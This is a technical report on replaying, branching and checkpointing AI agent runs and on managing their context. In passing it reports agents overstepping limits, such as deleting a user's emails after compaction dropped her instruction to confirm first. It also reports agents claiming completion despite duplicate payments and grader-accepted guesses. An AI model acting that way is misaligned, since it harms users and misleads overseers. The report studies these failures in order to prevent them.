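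Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model does a huge number of additions for every token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

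A graphics chip that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result every time, so rounding can't be the whole explanation. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* therefore attributes most of the variation to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions, so the reply to the shop's request can depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment. Because the model generates each token from the ones before it, one different token can change the rest of the reply, and the agent may call a different tool. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic.

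Engineers can write chip programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated its test with these programs, all 1,000 replies were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and that another team's improvements brought the reduction down to about 34 per cent. The popular serving software vLLM offers the feature in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance*. *Vosti* (2026) adds that these programs don't guarantee identical replies if the server's scheduler or cache gives them different inputs. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

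A company that rents its model can't control any of this. To reproduce an earlier run, it needs the model's original replies, because it can't count on getting the same ones again.

### Clocks, random numbers and outside services

Tool results also vary between runs. The ledger gains new rows, login tokens expire, and a website that worked on Tuesday may reject requests on Wednesday because it has received too many. The harness has to record every such result and return it during the replay, or run the tools in a simulation whose clock and random numbers it controls.

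A program usually takes random numbers from a long fixed sequence that starts from a seed. Its position in that sequence is part of its state, but is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show what happens when a snapshot omits this position. They used a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, saved 24 states partway through, and restored each state five times. A fixed script chose the actions, so no model was involved.

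The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved data had identical hashes. The copies agreed because they all started the random sequence from the beginning, while the original run had already used part of it. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original.

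Comparing restored copies of a snapshot with each other would not have revealed this fault, and neither would checking the final grade, which never changed.

### Conditions for a faithful replay

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give four conditions for reconstructing a run up to a chosen step:

1. The task, starting state, program code and settings are the same as in the original run.
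2. Given the same state, input and response, the agent software always does the same thing next.
3. The record contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. Before it returns a recorded response, the replay software checks that the request matches the original in position and content. It also checks the hash of each step it reuses.

The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls it before the chosen step.

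The fourth condition prevents a misleading result. Suppose the shop has updated its harness since Tuesday, and the new version no longer loads Monday's note. Without the check, a replay would build a prompt that lacks the note and then return the old reply, "query the test ledger". The reviewer might conclude that the note made no difference. With the check, the replay stops at the first request and reports that the request has changed.

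SymTrace, the software that Luan and colleagues built on these rules, restarts the agent system, intercepts its calls, and returns recorded responses up to the chosen step. From there the model and tools run live. They tried it on 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems. Replaying up to the faulty step and continuing live reproduced the failure in 80.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 68.0 per cent when they started from scratch.

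The gain is modest because most faults came early. In 71 per cent of cases, the replay could reuse only two or three recorded steps and ran the remaining steps live. When it reused nine or more, the gain grew to about 26 percentage points. A language model decided whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgments suggests that about 3 per cent were wrong.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 runs that had originally succeeded, three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. So an agent that fails once and succeeds on a second try may just have been lucky. In one case, an agent system had to find out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and failed because it couldn't extract the weather data. On a rerun it answered 30 per cent, which the automatic grader accepted, although the system wrote that it was relying on general historical patterns.

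### What a match has to compare

A team that says a run "replayed" may mean that the screen output was the same, that the database ended up the same, or only that the run failed again. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the difference between these meanings matters. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, without a model.

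They replayed the runs in two ways. In the first, they used the settings they had reconstructed from the archive, including the random seed. In the second, they also reset the random number generator to that seed before each interaction. They counted a run as a match only if it matched in two separate attempts.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
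| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the declared settings, the replay rate is 59 per cent by the first standard and 99 per cent by the last. One run took too long to finish, so its outcome is unknown. Of the 29 runs that failed the strict comparison, 25 printed a different expiry time for a login token, and 24 of those still reached the right database state. The other four printed the right text and got the right verdict, but left different rows in the phone app's database.

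The right standard depends on the purpose of the replay. An auditor who wants to know what the agent changed cares more about the database than about an expiry time on the screen. A developer who wants a live model to continue from the replayed point also cares about the printed text, because the model reads it and may react to it.

Even the strictest of these comparisons can miss differences between replays. Liu and Lu found two replays of one run that passed every check and had identical database rows, then had each one send a password-reset code. Both gave the same response but stored different codes, because their random generators had reached different positions. In another test, a program logged out and then tried to use the session's first login token. The token still worked in the replay with declared settings, and the program added an entry to a playlist. It failed in the replay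 with resets, because every login had produced the same token and logging out had cancelled it.

The result of a comparison also depends on when the data is exported, because AppWorld's grader changes which database the export function reads. If Liu and Lu had exported the data after grading in the usual way, their strict matches would have fallen from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, although the runs were the same. Anyone who reports that a run replayed should therefore state which data they compared, at what point, and with what original.

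The recorded code came from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and no model was used in the replays. The counts measure how well one old version of AppWorld can be reconstructed, not how current models would behave in it or how often replays fail in a company's own systems.

### Testing a fix against a recorded run

After an incident, developers usually change some code and want to know whether the change would have prevented it. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool for this. It works as follows:

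1. The developer marks the agent's boundaries, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next.
2. While the agent runs, Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent crosses a boundary. It numbers these crossings, so "agent[2]" is the second call to the model.
3. After an incident, the developer chooses which crossings should run live with the new code. All the others return their recorded outputs. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.
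4. A test checks what the agent did, such as whether the new code refused a payment.
5. The developer saves the record and the test with the program's code, and the test runs again after every later change.

In one of their examples, an agent refunded a customer an amount equal to the order number. The fix is a cap on refunds. The test replays the model's recorded request for that refund, runs the new refund tool on it, and checks that the tool refuses. If the test also replayed the refund tool's recorded output, it would report the refund whether or not the developer had added a cap.

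Chawla and Koul tried both approaches on six incidents, including the refund, a deleted production file, and an agent that sold 1,000 shares when the user wanted to sell about $1,000 worth. In all six, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code, while the tests with only recorded outputs failed on both versions. They then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". The cut-point tests flagged 51 of these changes. Another 110 changes made no difference for the recorded input, and the remaining 31 affected details that the tests ignored on purpose. None of the changes the tests missed would have let the recorded mistake happen again.

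The last result also shows a weakness of building a test from one incident: it tries only one input, so it won't detect if the cap fails for some other amount. The six incidents are short and invented, the models are simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together. Chronicle's check on the replay is weaker than the fourth condition above, because it counts how often the agent crosses each boundary but doesn't check the order of the crossings. The study shows that the method works in principle, but not how many real incidents it could handle.

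### Branching from step six

Suppose Tuesday's mistake had also cost the shop money. Before anyone notices the wrong report, a colleague asks the agent to pay customer two what the shop still owes her. She has returned goods worth 40 euros and was refunded 15 euros three weeks ago, so the shop owes her 25. In its first five steps, the agent reads her file, finds the order, checks the refund policy, confirms the return and looks up her bank details. At step six, it queries the test ledger for earlier refunds and gets an empty result. At step seven, it pays her 40 euros.

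To find out whether the empty result caused the overpayment, the reviewer can branch the run:

1. The replay software returns the recorded responses for steps one to five, and then the model's recorded query at step six.
2. It replaces the empty result with the row from the live ledger, "15 euros refunded".
3. From step seven, the model runs live. A stub, which is a small program that stands in for the payment tool, notes the amount and returns a confirmation without moving any money.
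4. The reviewer runs 20 such continuations, and then another 20 with the original, empty result.

The results might look like this:

| Ledger result at step six | Continuations | Overpaid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, as in the original run | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| "15 euros refunded" | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The difference is 75 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 95 points. The reviewer can conclude that the empty result was a major cause of the overpayment.

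The second set of 20 runs is essential, because an agent may recover by itself. In three of those runs, for example, it might have noticed the words "part refunded" in the order history. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call this control a paired placebo. They let a model propose one replacement action *a′* at step *t* of a failed run, and score it as

(1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a′*) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ),

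where *a*ₜ is the agent's original action, *k* is the number of continuations, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Their tasks come from the simulated back office of an online shop. They started with 78 failures that agents had mostly repeated when they tried the task again, and dropped 16 of them because the agent succeeded too often after a restart with nothing changed. On the remaining 62, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo did, although the differences between the models were too small for a reliable ranking.

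Canale and Soulis use five continuations on each side. That is reasonable for an average over 62 failures, but too few for one customer's complaint. If four of five continuations overpaid with the empty result and one of five with the changed one, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

The changed result also has to fit the rest of the simulated world. If the agent queries the ledger again at step eight and gets an empty result that contradicts the changed one, the reviewer is testing how the agent handles a contradiction. If the provider has since replaced the model, the branch tests the new model.

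To test the effect of Monday's note, the reviewer would create a separate branch from the first request of the report run, remove the note, run the agent repeatedly, and count how often it picks the live ledger. The reviewer would then do the same with the note in place. With both counts, the reviewer could replace "likely" in the list of findings with a number.

### Searching for the decisive step

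In the refund run, the reviewer already suspected step six. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool for cases where nobody knows where to look. It treats each action *a*ₖ as a draw from the model's probabilities given everything the model has received so far, *s*ₖ:

*a*ₖ ~ π(· | *s*ₖ).

The tool can make five kinds of change at a step. It can let the model decide again, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model. The search uses the first of these:

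1. Keep all the recorded actions before step *k*.
2. Let the model decide step *k* again, with nothing changed, and run everything after it live.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the bad outcome occurs.
4. Do the same for every other step and compare the rates.

This comparison can make early steps look important when they aren't. Repeating step two may prevent the overpayment only because steps six and seven then run again as well. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which repeating the decision still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. If the agent often avoids the overpayment when it repeats step six, but rarely when it repeats step seven, the point of commitment is step six.

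This rule can't share the blame between two steps that cause a failure only together. For that, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors. In one test, the outcome was bad only if steps one and two both went wrong. The published total implies that each went wrong 30 per cent of the time when repeated. Repeating both therefore lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Repeating either one alone lowers it from 1 to 0.3, and those two effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the total. The Shapley value averages over the cases in which the other step stays fixed or runs again:

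½ × (1 − 0.3) + ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) = 0.455.

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. In a separate test with one decisive step, it identified that step.

Both tests used small artificial models in which Shah had set the correct answer in advance. They show that the calculations work, but not that the tool finds the cause of failures in real agents. The search also takes a lot of computation, since searching a 50-step run with 20 continuations per step requires 1,000 partial runs. Shah does not cover tools with real side effects, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

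### How a replay can pay twice

If the reviewer had branched the refund run with the real payment tool attached, the 40 continuations could have sent customer two 40 payments. A resumed run can make the same mistake when nobody is experimenting:

1. At step seven, the harness sends the payment request and the bank pays 40 euros.
2. The harness crashes before it saves the result.
3. A new harness restores the checkpoint from the end of step six.
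4. The model sees no payment in its history and asks for one, and the bank pays another 40 euros.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this in LangGraph, a widely used framework that builds agents out of connected units called nodes. In its example, one node sends a payment and fetches the receipt, and LangGraph saves the state only after the whole node finishes. An attacker who controls the receipt server can exploit the time between the payment and the save to get a second payment from a single approval.

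The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique code for one intended operation. The harness creates a key for the refund before the first attempt, stores it where a restore can't erase it, and sends it with the request. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of issuing a second refund.

Checking the ledger before trying again often prevents duplicates, but it can fail when the original request is still in transit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services. When a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first, and repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56 per cent of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and tried again just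 before the first request arrived. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. Offering an idempotency key for every such action cut the rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a report of completion does not rule out a duplicate.

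The key works only if it stays the same on the second attempt, and the model isn't a reliable source for it. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied AppWorld agents whose code crashed after some of its actions had taken effect. Of 143 such cases, 30 led to further harm, and two thirds of those involved a duplicate. In a small pilot with one model, they asked the model to label its operations so that software could block repeats. Harm did not fall noticeably, because the model rewrote its code and gave the same operation a new label.

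Software could also derive the key from the content of the request, but two legitimate refunds of 40 euros to the same customer could then share a key. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, such keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but they would also have matched actions the task required in 30 cases. Having the harness assign the key and keep it with the approval is safer, though the harness must still decide whether a reworded request is the same refund. Keys also don't prevent the remaining third of the harm, such as an order for the wrong product.

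The shop should also check that its tools pass on the key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout protocol requires a key in its web interface but makes it optional in its version for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools.

A stub is the better protection for a branch. Li's sandbox copies the rules of the payment company Stripe, which rejects a known key if the details have changed. A continuation that correctly pays 25 euros under the old key would get an error that never occurred in the original run, and with a new key it would move real money. The stub should also add each simulated payment to the simulated ledger. As Luan and colleagues point out, returning a recorded success message doesn't recreate what the original action produced, so without that entry an agent would not find its refund in the ledger.

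### Checkpoints in current frameworks

Frameworks differ in what they save and how much they rerun after a crash. Temporal provides durable execution, which lets a long-running program continue after its machine fails. AgentRewind is a research system that returns agents to an earlier point.

| System | What it saves | What happens after a crash or restore | Where a second refund could come from |
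|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A history of events, including the results of finished operations | It reruns the program from the start with the recorded results until it reaches unfinished work | An operation that finished but had not yet reported its result |
| LangGraph | The agent's state after each node | It starts the unfinished node again | Any payment inside that node |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Each event, in an append-only log | A new harness reads the log and continues from the last event | A payment that went through just before the crash, with no event in the log |
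| AgentRewind | The agent's context and workspace | It restores both and answers repeated outside calls from its log | A new call that has no match in the log |

Temporal's method is close to re-executing the harness, so it depends on the second of the four conditions. The program has to do the same thing every time it gets the same results. Developers therefore put model calls, clock readings and random numbers into separate operations, and Temporal records the results. Chawla and Koul note that Temporal can also test changed code against an old history. LangGraph is convenient for branching because developers can go back to an earlier node and continue from there, but they have to supply their own stubs.

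The size of the saved unit affects whether a refund can be paid twice. In LangGraph, a developer can put the payment in its own node, so that a failed receipt check no longer repeats it. The harness can still crash between the bank's payment and the save, and only the key prevents a second payment in that case.

Other research systems try to limit the damage. Trofimov and Novikov describe Cordon, which holds an agent's actions back and releases them together, and Atomix, which combines keys with steps that undo earlier actions. Undoing is a weak remedy for payments. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later pays it back, since the customer was still charged twice. (A restore may also leave old state on the model server, where none of these checkpoints reach.)

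A harness can make recovery much easier by writing two entries for each payment, one with the key before it sends the request and one with the result afterwards. If a resumed run finds the first entry without the second, the payment may have gone through, and the run can send the request again with the same key.

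## Keeping the working context from growing without limit

Suppose Monday's investigation had taken 100 steps, with thousands of ledger rows and a long email exchange. Even without old notes in the prompt, the task's own history would have become a problem. A longer prompt costs more money and may make the agent's work worse. If the prompt keeps growing, it eventually exceeds the context window. The harness then has to remove something, and it may remove information the agent still needs.

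### What growth costs

In the 100-step run from the storage estimate, where every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 10.1 million input tokens in all. Now suppose the harness never sends more than 20,000 tokens at once. The first ten prompts grow as before and add up to 110,000 tokens, and the other 90 contain 20,000 each:

110,000 + 90 × 20,000 = 1.91 million tokens.

With the cap, the total grows in step with the length of the run, not with its square.

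Prompt caching lowers the bill without freeing any space in the context window. A model server computes intermediate values for every token in a prompt and can keep them in a KV cache. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses those values, and the provider charges less for that part. The model still attends to all of the text, so a misleading email has the same influence whether or not the server has cached it.

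Caching also reduces the savings from removing text, because a cache match has to start at the first token. If the harness cuts an old message, the server has to process everything after the cut again. The table below applies this to the 100-step run. *CONTEXTRENDER* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) prices new input at $2 per million tokens and cached input at a quarter of that. The last column assumes a tenth instead.

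| What the harness does | Input tokens | No caching | Cached text at a quarter of the price | Cached text at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $5.35 | $2.38 |
| Drops the oldest 2,000 tokens at every step after the tenth | 1.91 million | $3.82 | $3.69 | $3.66 |
| Cuts the history to 10,000 tokens each time the prompt reaches 20,000 | 1.55 million | $3.10 | $1.35 | $0.99 |

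With cached text at a tenth of the price, trimming at every step costs more than keeping everything, although the model receives less than a fifth of the tokens. Trimming in larger, rarer cuts is cheapest in every column because the cache works again between cuts. (These figures leave out the model's output and treat the whole prompt as new after a cut. In practice the standing instructions at the top would stay cached.)

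The same logic applies to replacing history with a summary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* that this saves money when the history is more than ten times as long as the summary. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, processing the summary once at full price is then cheaper than reading the old history once from the cache. For web searches, the history was 20 to 80 times as long as their summaries. A run with many steps left can save money at a lower ratio, because it reads the shorter prompt many times.

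### The evidence for context rot

Even a cheap long prompt can make a model perform worse. This decline in performance as the context grows is called "context rot", a term that Li and colleagues trace to a 2025 report by the database company Chroma. Researchers had found by 2023 that models overlook information in the middle of long inputs. Work from 2025 found that irrelevant or even empty text in the input also lowers accuracy. Most of these tests used one long input, whereas an agent builds up its context over many steps.

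Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four large open models as search agents on questions that can take dozens of web searches to answer, and classified how each run ended. As runs got longer, accuracy fell sharply, and more runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer it was unsure of. This happened long before the context window of 200,000 or more tokens was full.

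That pattern alone proves little, since hard questions take longer and agents fail them more often. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at questions that the same model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. Failures on these questions still often took this form, so the agents were stopping early on questions they could answer. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed searches also ended inconclusively more often. Telling the agent to keep searching barely helped. With GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, the instruction lowered the share of inconclusive endings from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent.

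Shortening the history had a much larger effect. When the history of another model, Qwen3.5, reached 32,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. Inconclusive endings on BrowseComp fell from 53.4 to 2.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 35.0 to 46.6 per cent. Some of the gain may come from searching for longer, since the agent made 57.7 tool calls per question instead of 21.7. However, 38 per cent of runs reached a limit without giving an answer. When the harness waited until 64,000 tokens to summarise, the agent gave up far more often, but accuracy was 45.0 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

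Xia and colleagues tested whether extra effort alone was enough by running the plain agent several times on each question, discarding answers the agent was unsure of and taking a majority vote. With equal numbers of tool calls, this matched or beat the best way of shortening the history on one of three benchmarks. Shortening the history worked better on the other two, where agents gave up more often.

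### Evidence that points the other way

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes the decline to the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and a task needs *H* dependent steps, the agent succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. An agent that is right on 95 per cent of steps completes 66 per cent of 8-step tasks but only 19 per cent of 32-step ones, even if prompt length has no effect.

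Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of several account balances through a series of transactions. For three of the four, each task came in three versions:

- In the natural version, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history.
- In the compressed version, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns, but the harness kept only recent history and some carried-over state.
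- In the padded version, it received all the instructions in a single turn.

The results are slopes in log-odds for each doubling of the number of steps. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a slope of −0.44 multiplies them by e^−0.44, or about 0.64. The slope was −0.44 for natural context, −0.69 for compressed and −0.40 for padded. The last is statistically indistinguishable from the first. If an agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time at two steps, the natural slope would bring it down to about 61 per cent at 32 steps, and the compressed slope to about 36 per cent. (In the actual tests, the compressed version also started lower.)

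Mittal concludes that the cause is "step count, not context length", but the experiment's design doesn't establish this. All three versions had the same number of steps, so step count can't explain why the compressed one declined faster. Its agents had lost information, and they couldn't update a balance they no longer had. The padded version contained no extra text despite its name, so none of the three tested the same work with a longer context. Accuracy per step also fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Either errors carried forward from earlier steps or a growing context could have caused this.

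Mittal's projections to real benchmarks need caution too. Mittal gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 per cent success on 8-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2 per cent. Averaging over many models and tasks might explain the gap, since a few very reliable ones would raise the average, but Mittal doesn't describe such a calculation.

| | Xia and colleagues | Mittal |
|---|---|---|
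| Task | Find a fact through many searches | Carry out instructions that build on one another |
| What the old text mostly contains | Searches, many of them fruitless | Values that later steps need |
| Scale | Context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens | 2 to 32 steps, with no token counts given |
| Models | Large open models from late 2025 and 2026 | Mostly older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku |
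| Effect of shortening the history | More correct answers, more searching | Faster decline |

The two results are compatible. Removing failed searches can help an agent that would otherwise give up, while removing account balances hurts an agent that has to update them. For a harness, what to remove therefore matters more than how much to remove. Neither study isolates the effect of length, which would require changing only the amount of irrelevant text while keeping the steps and useful information the same.

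### Truncation

The simplest method is to drop the oldest messages. It needs no extra model call, and an engineer can predict what will disappear. But the first messages often contain the instructions. In Monday's run, the finance team's rule, "use only the test ledger", would be dropped first.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of loss in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They placed an instruction in the first user message of a history about 100,000 tokens long, then kept only the five most recent turns. At most 0.4 per cent of the instructions survived. In real programming jobs, where the instructions came from the original problem report, 17.5 per cent survived, because agents sometimes repeated an instruction while working. A harness can avoid most of this loss by exempting the user's messages, which are usually short, from truncation.

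### Observation masking

Observation masking replaces old tool results with placeholders such as "[result removed]" and leaves the user's messages and the model's own text unchanged. On Monday, the ledger rule would stay in the prompt, and the agent could still see that it had queried the ledger, but not the rows the query returned.

Xia and colleagues compared similar methods with summaries and with sub-agents that return only a short result. The table shows averages across their three benchmarks.

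| What the harness does | Qwen3.5: accuracy | Tool calls | GLM-4.7: accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 54.4% | 16 | 51.8% | 20 |
| Drops all tool results but the last at a set length | 60.3% | 27 | 59.5% | 31 |
| Keeps tool results from the latest three turns | 60.1% | 31 | 59.9% | 35 |
| The same, plus summaries | 62.9% | 33 | 60.2% | 35 |
| Summarises at a set length | 59.3% | 52 | 60.4% | 47 |
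| Lets the agent use sub-agents | 64.9% | 44 | 57.5% | 45 |

Dropping old results was about as accurate as summarising and took far fewer tool calls. Of these five remedies, sub-agents gave the best result with Qwen3.5 and the weakest with GLM-4.7, which Xia and colleagues attribute to GLM-4.7 being a weaker agent. The ranking comes from search tasks, where old web pages often lose their value, and may not hold for programming or accounting.

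Masking fails when a late step needs an early result. Kashmira and colleagues give an example from AppWorld, the simulated set of apps also used in the replay studies, in which an agent has to settle a shared dinner bill. At turn 8 the agent looks up three roommates, Kathryn, Troy and Nancy, and at turns 15 and 16 it sends payment requests to Kathryn and Troy. At turn 18 it has to pay Nancy, but her email address appears only in the result from turn 8. A rule that keeps only recent results has dropped that result by then, and so has a rule that keeps text about payments, because a contact list isn't about payments.

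Kashmira and colleagues measured how often this happens by applying such rules to recorded runs with a history budget of 6,000 tokens. Selection by age alone kept 96 per cent of the results that the agent reused within three turns, but only 19 per cent of those it reused after more than 25 turns. If a result has been masked, the agent can usually run the tool again, but this requires another call and may return a different result.

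### Compaction and its timing

Compaction can keep a conclusion from a tool result without keeping the whole result, so in principle it loses less than masking. But a model usually has to write the summary, and compaction can fail if a setting is wrong, if it runs at a bad time, or if the summary omits something important.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe training a model at the Chinese company Tencent to work in a Linux terminal, with some tasks running to hundreds of turns. In one training campaign, the settings requested summaries of a length that didn't match the available context, so 98.3 per cent of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work they had already finished, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs reached their time limits.

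This was a configuration error, so it doesn't show how good model-written summaries are. Such an error is hard to notice. The runs still produced results and rewards, and the longer runs could have been mistaken for more thorough work. Yang and colleagues warn that penalising long runs would not have fixed the cause. A harness should therefore record whether each compaction succeeded and, if it failed, what the harness used instead.

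Timing matters because a summary can interrupt unfinished work. Many systems summarise the context when it reaches a fixed length. Li and colleagues describe a search agent that verified several facts about a mushroom's name, lost them in a badly timed summary and guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of "Medusa mushroom". They also tracked a small model's answers to mathematics problems through 12 summaries at fixed intervals. After a summary, 1,486 answers changed from wrong to right and 1,009 (40.4 per cent of these changes) from right to wrong. They did not report how often answers change without a summary, so the summaries may not have caused all of these changes.

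In the proposed alternative, SelfCompact, the harness regularly prompts the model to judge whether it is a good moment to compact the context. The model has to quote evidence from its own work, for example that it has finished part of the task, and the harness compacts only if the answer is yes. On mathematics problems, average scores were 1.5 to 7.2 points higher than with compacting at fixed intervals, depending on the model, for nearly the same number of tokens. On search tasks, SelfCompact scored 5 to 9 points higher than keeping the full context and cost 30 to 70 per cent less. Only giving the model a summary tool was less effective, because some models called it at bad moments and others hardly used it.

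### Rules that disappear

A summary can describe the task correctly but leave out conditions on how the agent may do it. Wang and colleagues call these conditions side constraints. Side constraints, such as the test-ledger rule, apply for the rest of a session or until someone withdraws them.

The first experiment imitates an incident from February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm first. In the experiment, an agent was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a scripted message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

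The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction remained (8 per cent). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. This may be because "suggest deletions" had become "delete" in some summaries, so the repeated instruction conflicted with the changed task.

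For a broader test, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, which contains long histories of chats, tool use and research. They inserted 15 different constraints, had several compactors shorten the histories, and used a model to judge whether each constraint was still there. On average, the compactors kept 17 per cent of the constraints.

The 17 per cent average covers very different systems. Two simple methods kept almost nothing, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent in its best setting and 6.7 per cent in its worst. The chat histories were also unusually hard to summarise, since each joined about 128 separate conversations and there was some reason to treat an instruction from the first as finished. The average is therefore not an estimate for any particular product. But no compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 constraints that people had written in real software problem reports, so the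 loss also occurred there.

Wording and position made some difference to whether constraints survived. In the tool-use histories, one compactor kept 24 per cent of plainly worded constraints and 38 per cent of those introduced as "important". Constraints near the end of a history usually survived more often, and repeating a constraint helped up to a point. Retention reached about 90 per cent for histories of 10,000 tokens. Compacting earlier might therefore keep more constraints each time, but it also means compacting more often. If a constraint had an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. This is a calculation, as Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

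Their most effective remedy stores the constraints in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into the list, which the harness adds to the prompt after every compaction. The lists contained 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints, whereas the summaries alone had kept between 1 and 12 per cent, depending on the type of history. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent, which is close to guessing on a test with two possible answers, to between 93 and 96 per cent. Asking the summariser to preserve constraints also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40 per cent of them in the chats.

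This supports Shah and Kathrotia's earlier proposal to extract the user's constraints before compaction. But the constraints on such a list expire. If nobody removes the test-ledger rule when the investigation ends, the agent will keep obeying it for the rest of the session. Each entry needs its scope and end date as well as its text.

### Fresh context between phases

If a task has clear stages, the harness can discard the whole conversation at the end of each one and build a new prompt from saved records. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, do this for engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a metal part. Their agent works through a plan that an engineer has approved. For each step of the plan, it writes the commands, checks the result and corrects any mistakes, and it starts each of these activities with a new prompt. The harness fills in the same template every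 time:

1. the current activity, the current step and the location of the files
2. the full plan for this step, including how to check the result
3. an inventory of the simulation model built so far

Everything else stays in files that the agent can open. No model has to summarise the conversation, although the agent writes notes on failed attempts.

In 18 test runs, prompts started at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 model calls. Sixteen of the runs gave a result within 10 per cent of the reference value. The test shows that resets keep the prompt short, but not that they make the agent more accurate, because Lei and colleagues did not run the same tasks with an ordinary growing context.

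Both failures involved mistakes that passed their own step's checks. In one, two steps used different units, and the conflict appeared only when the agent extracted the final result. The agent then damaged the model while trying to repair it. In the other, the agent reported a stress with the wrong sign, and neither its checks nor the AI reviewer standing in for an engineer detected the error. An agent that sees one step at a time needs checks that compare steps.

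The template must also include any rule that applies throughout the task. Lei and colleagues' agent never receives the original problem description during the building phase, so any condition left out of a step's plan is also absent from that step's starting prompt. The shop could split Monday's investigation into collecting transactions, comparing them with the emails and writing the findings, but it would need to put the test-ledger rule in all three prompts.

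### State in files

Some tasks have no natural stages, or their stages are very long. The agent can then keep its progress in files and rebuild its prompt at every step. *InfiAgent*, a framework that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, present for such tasks, builds the prompt as

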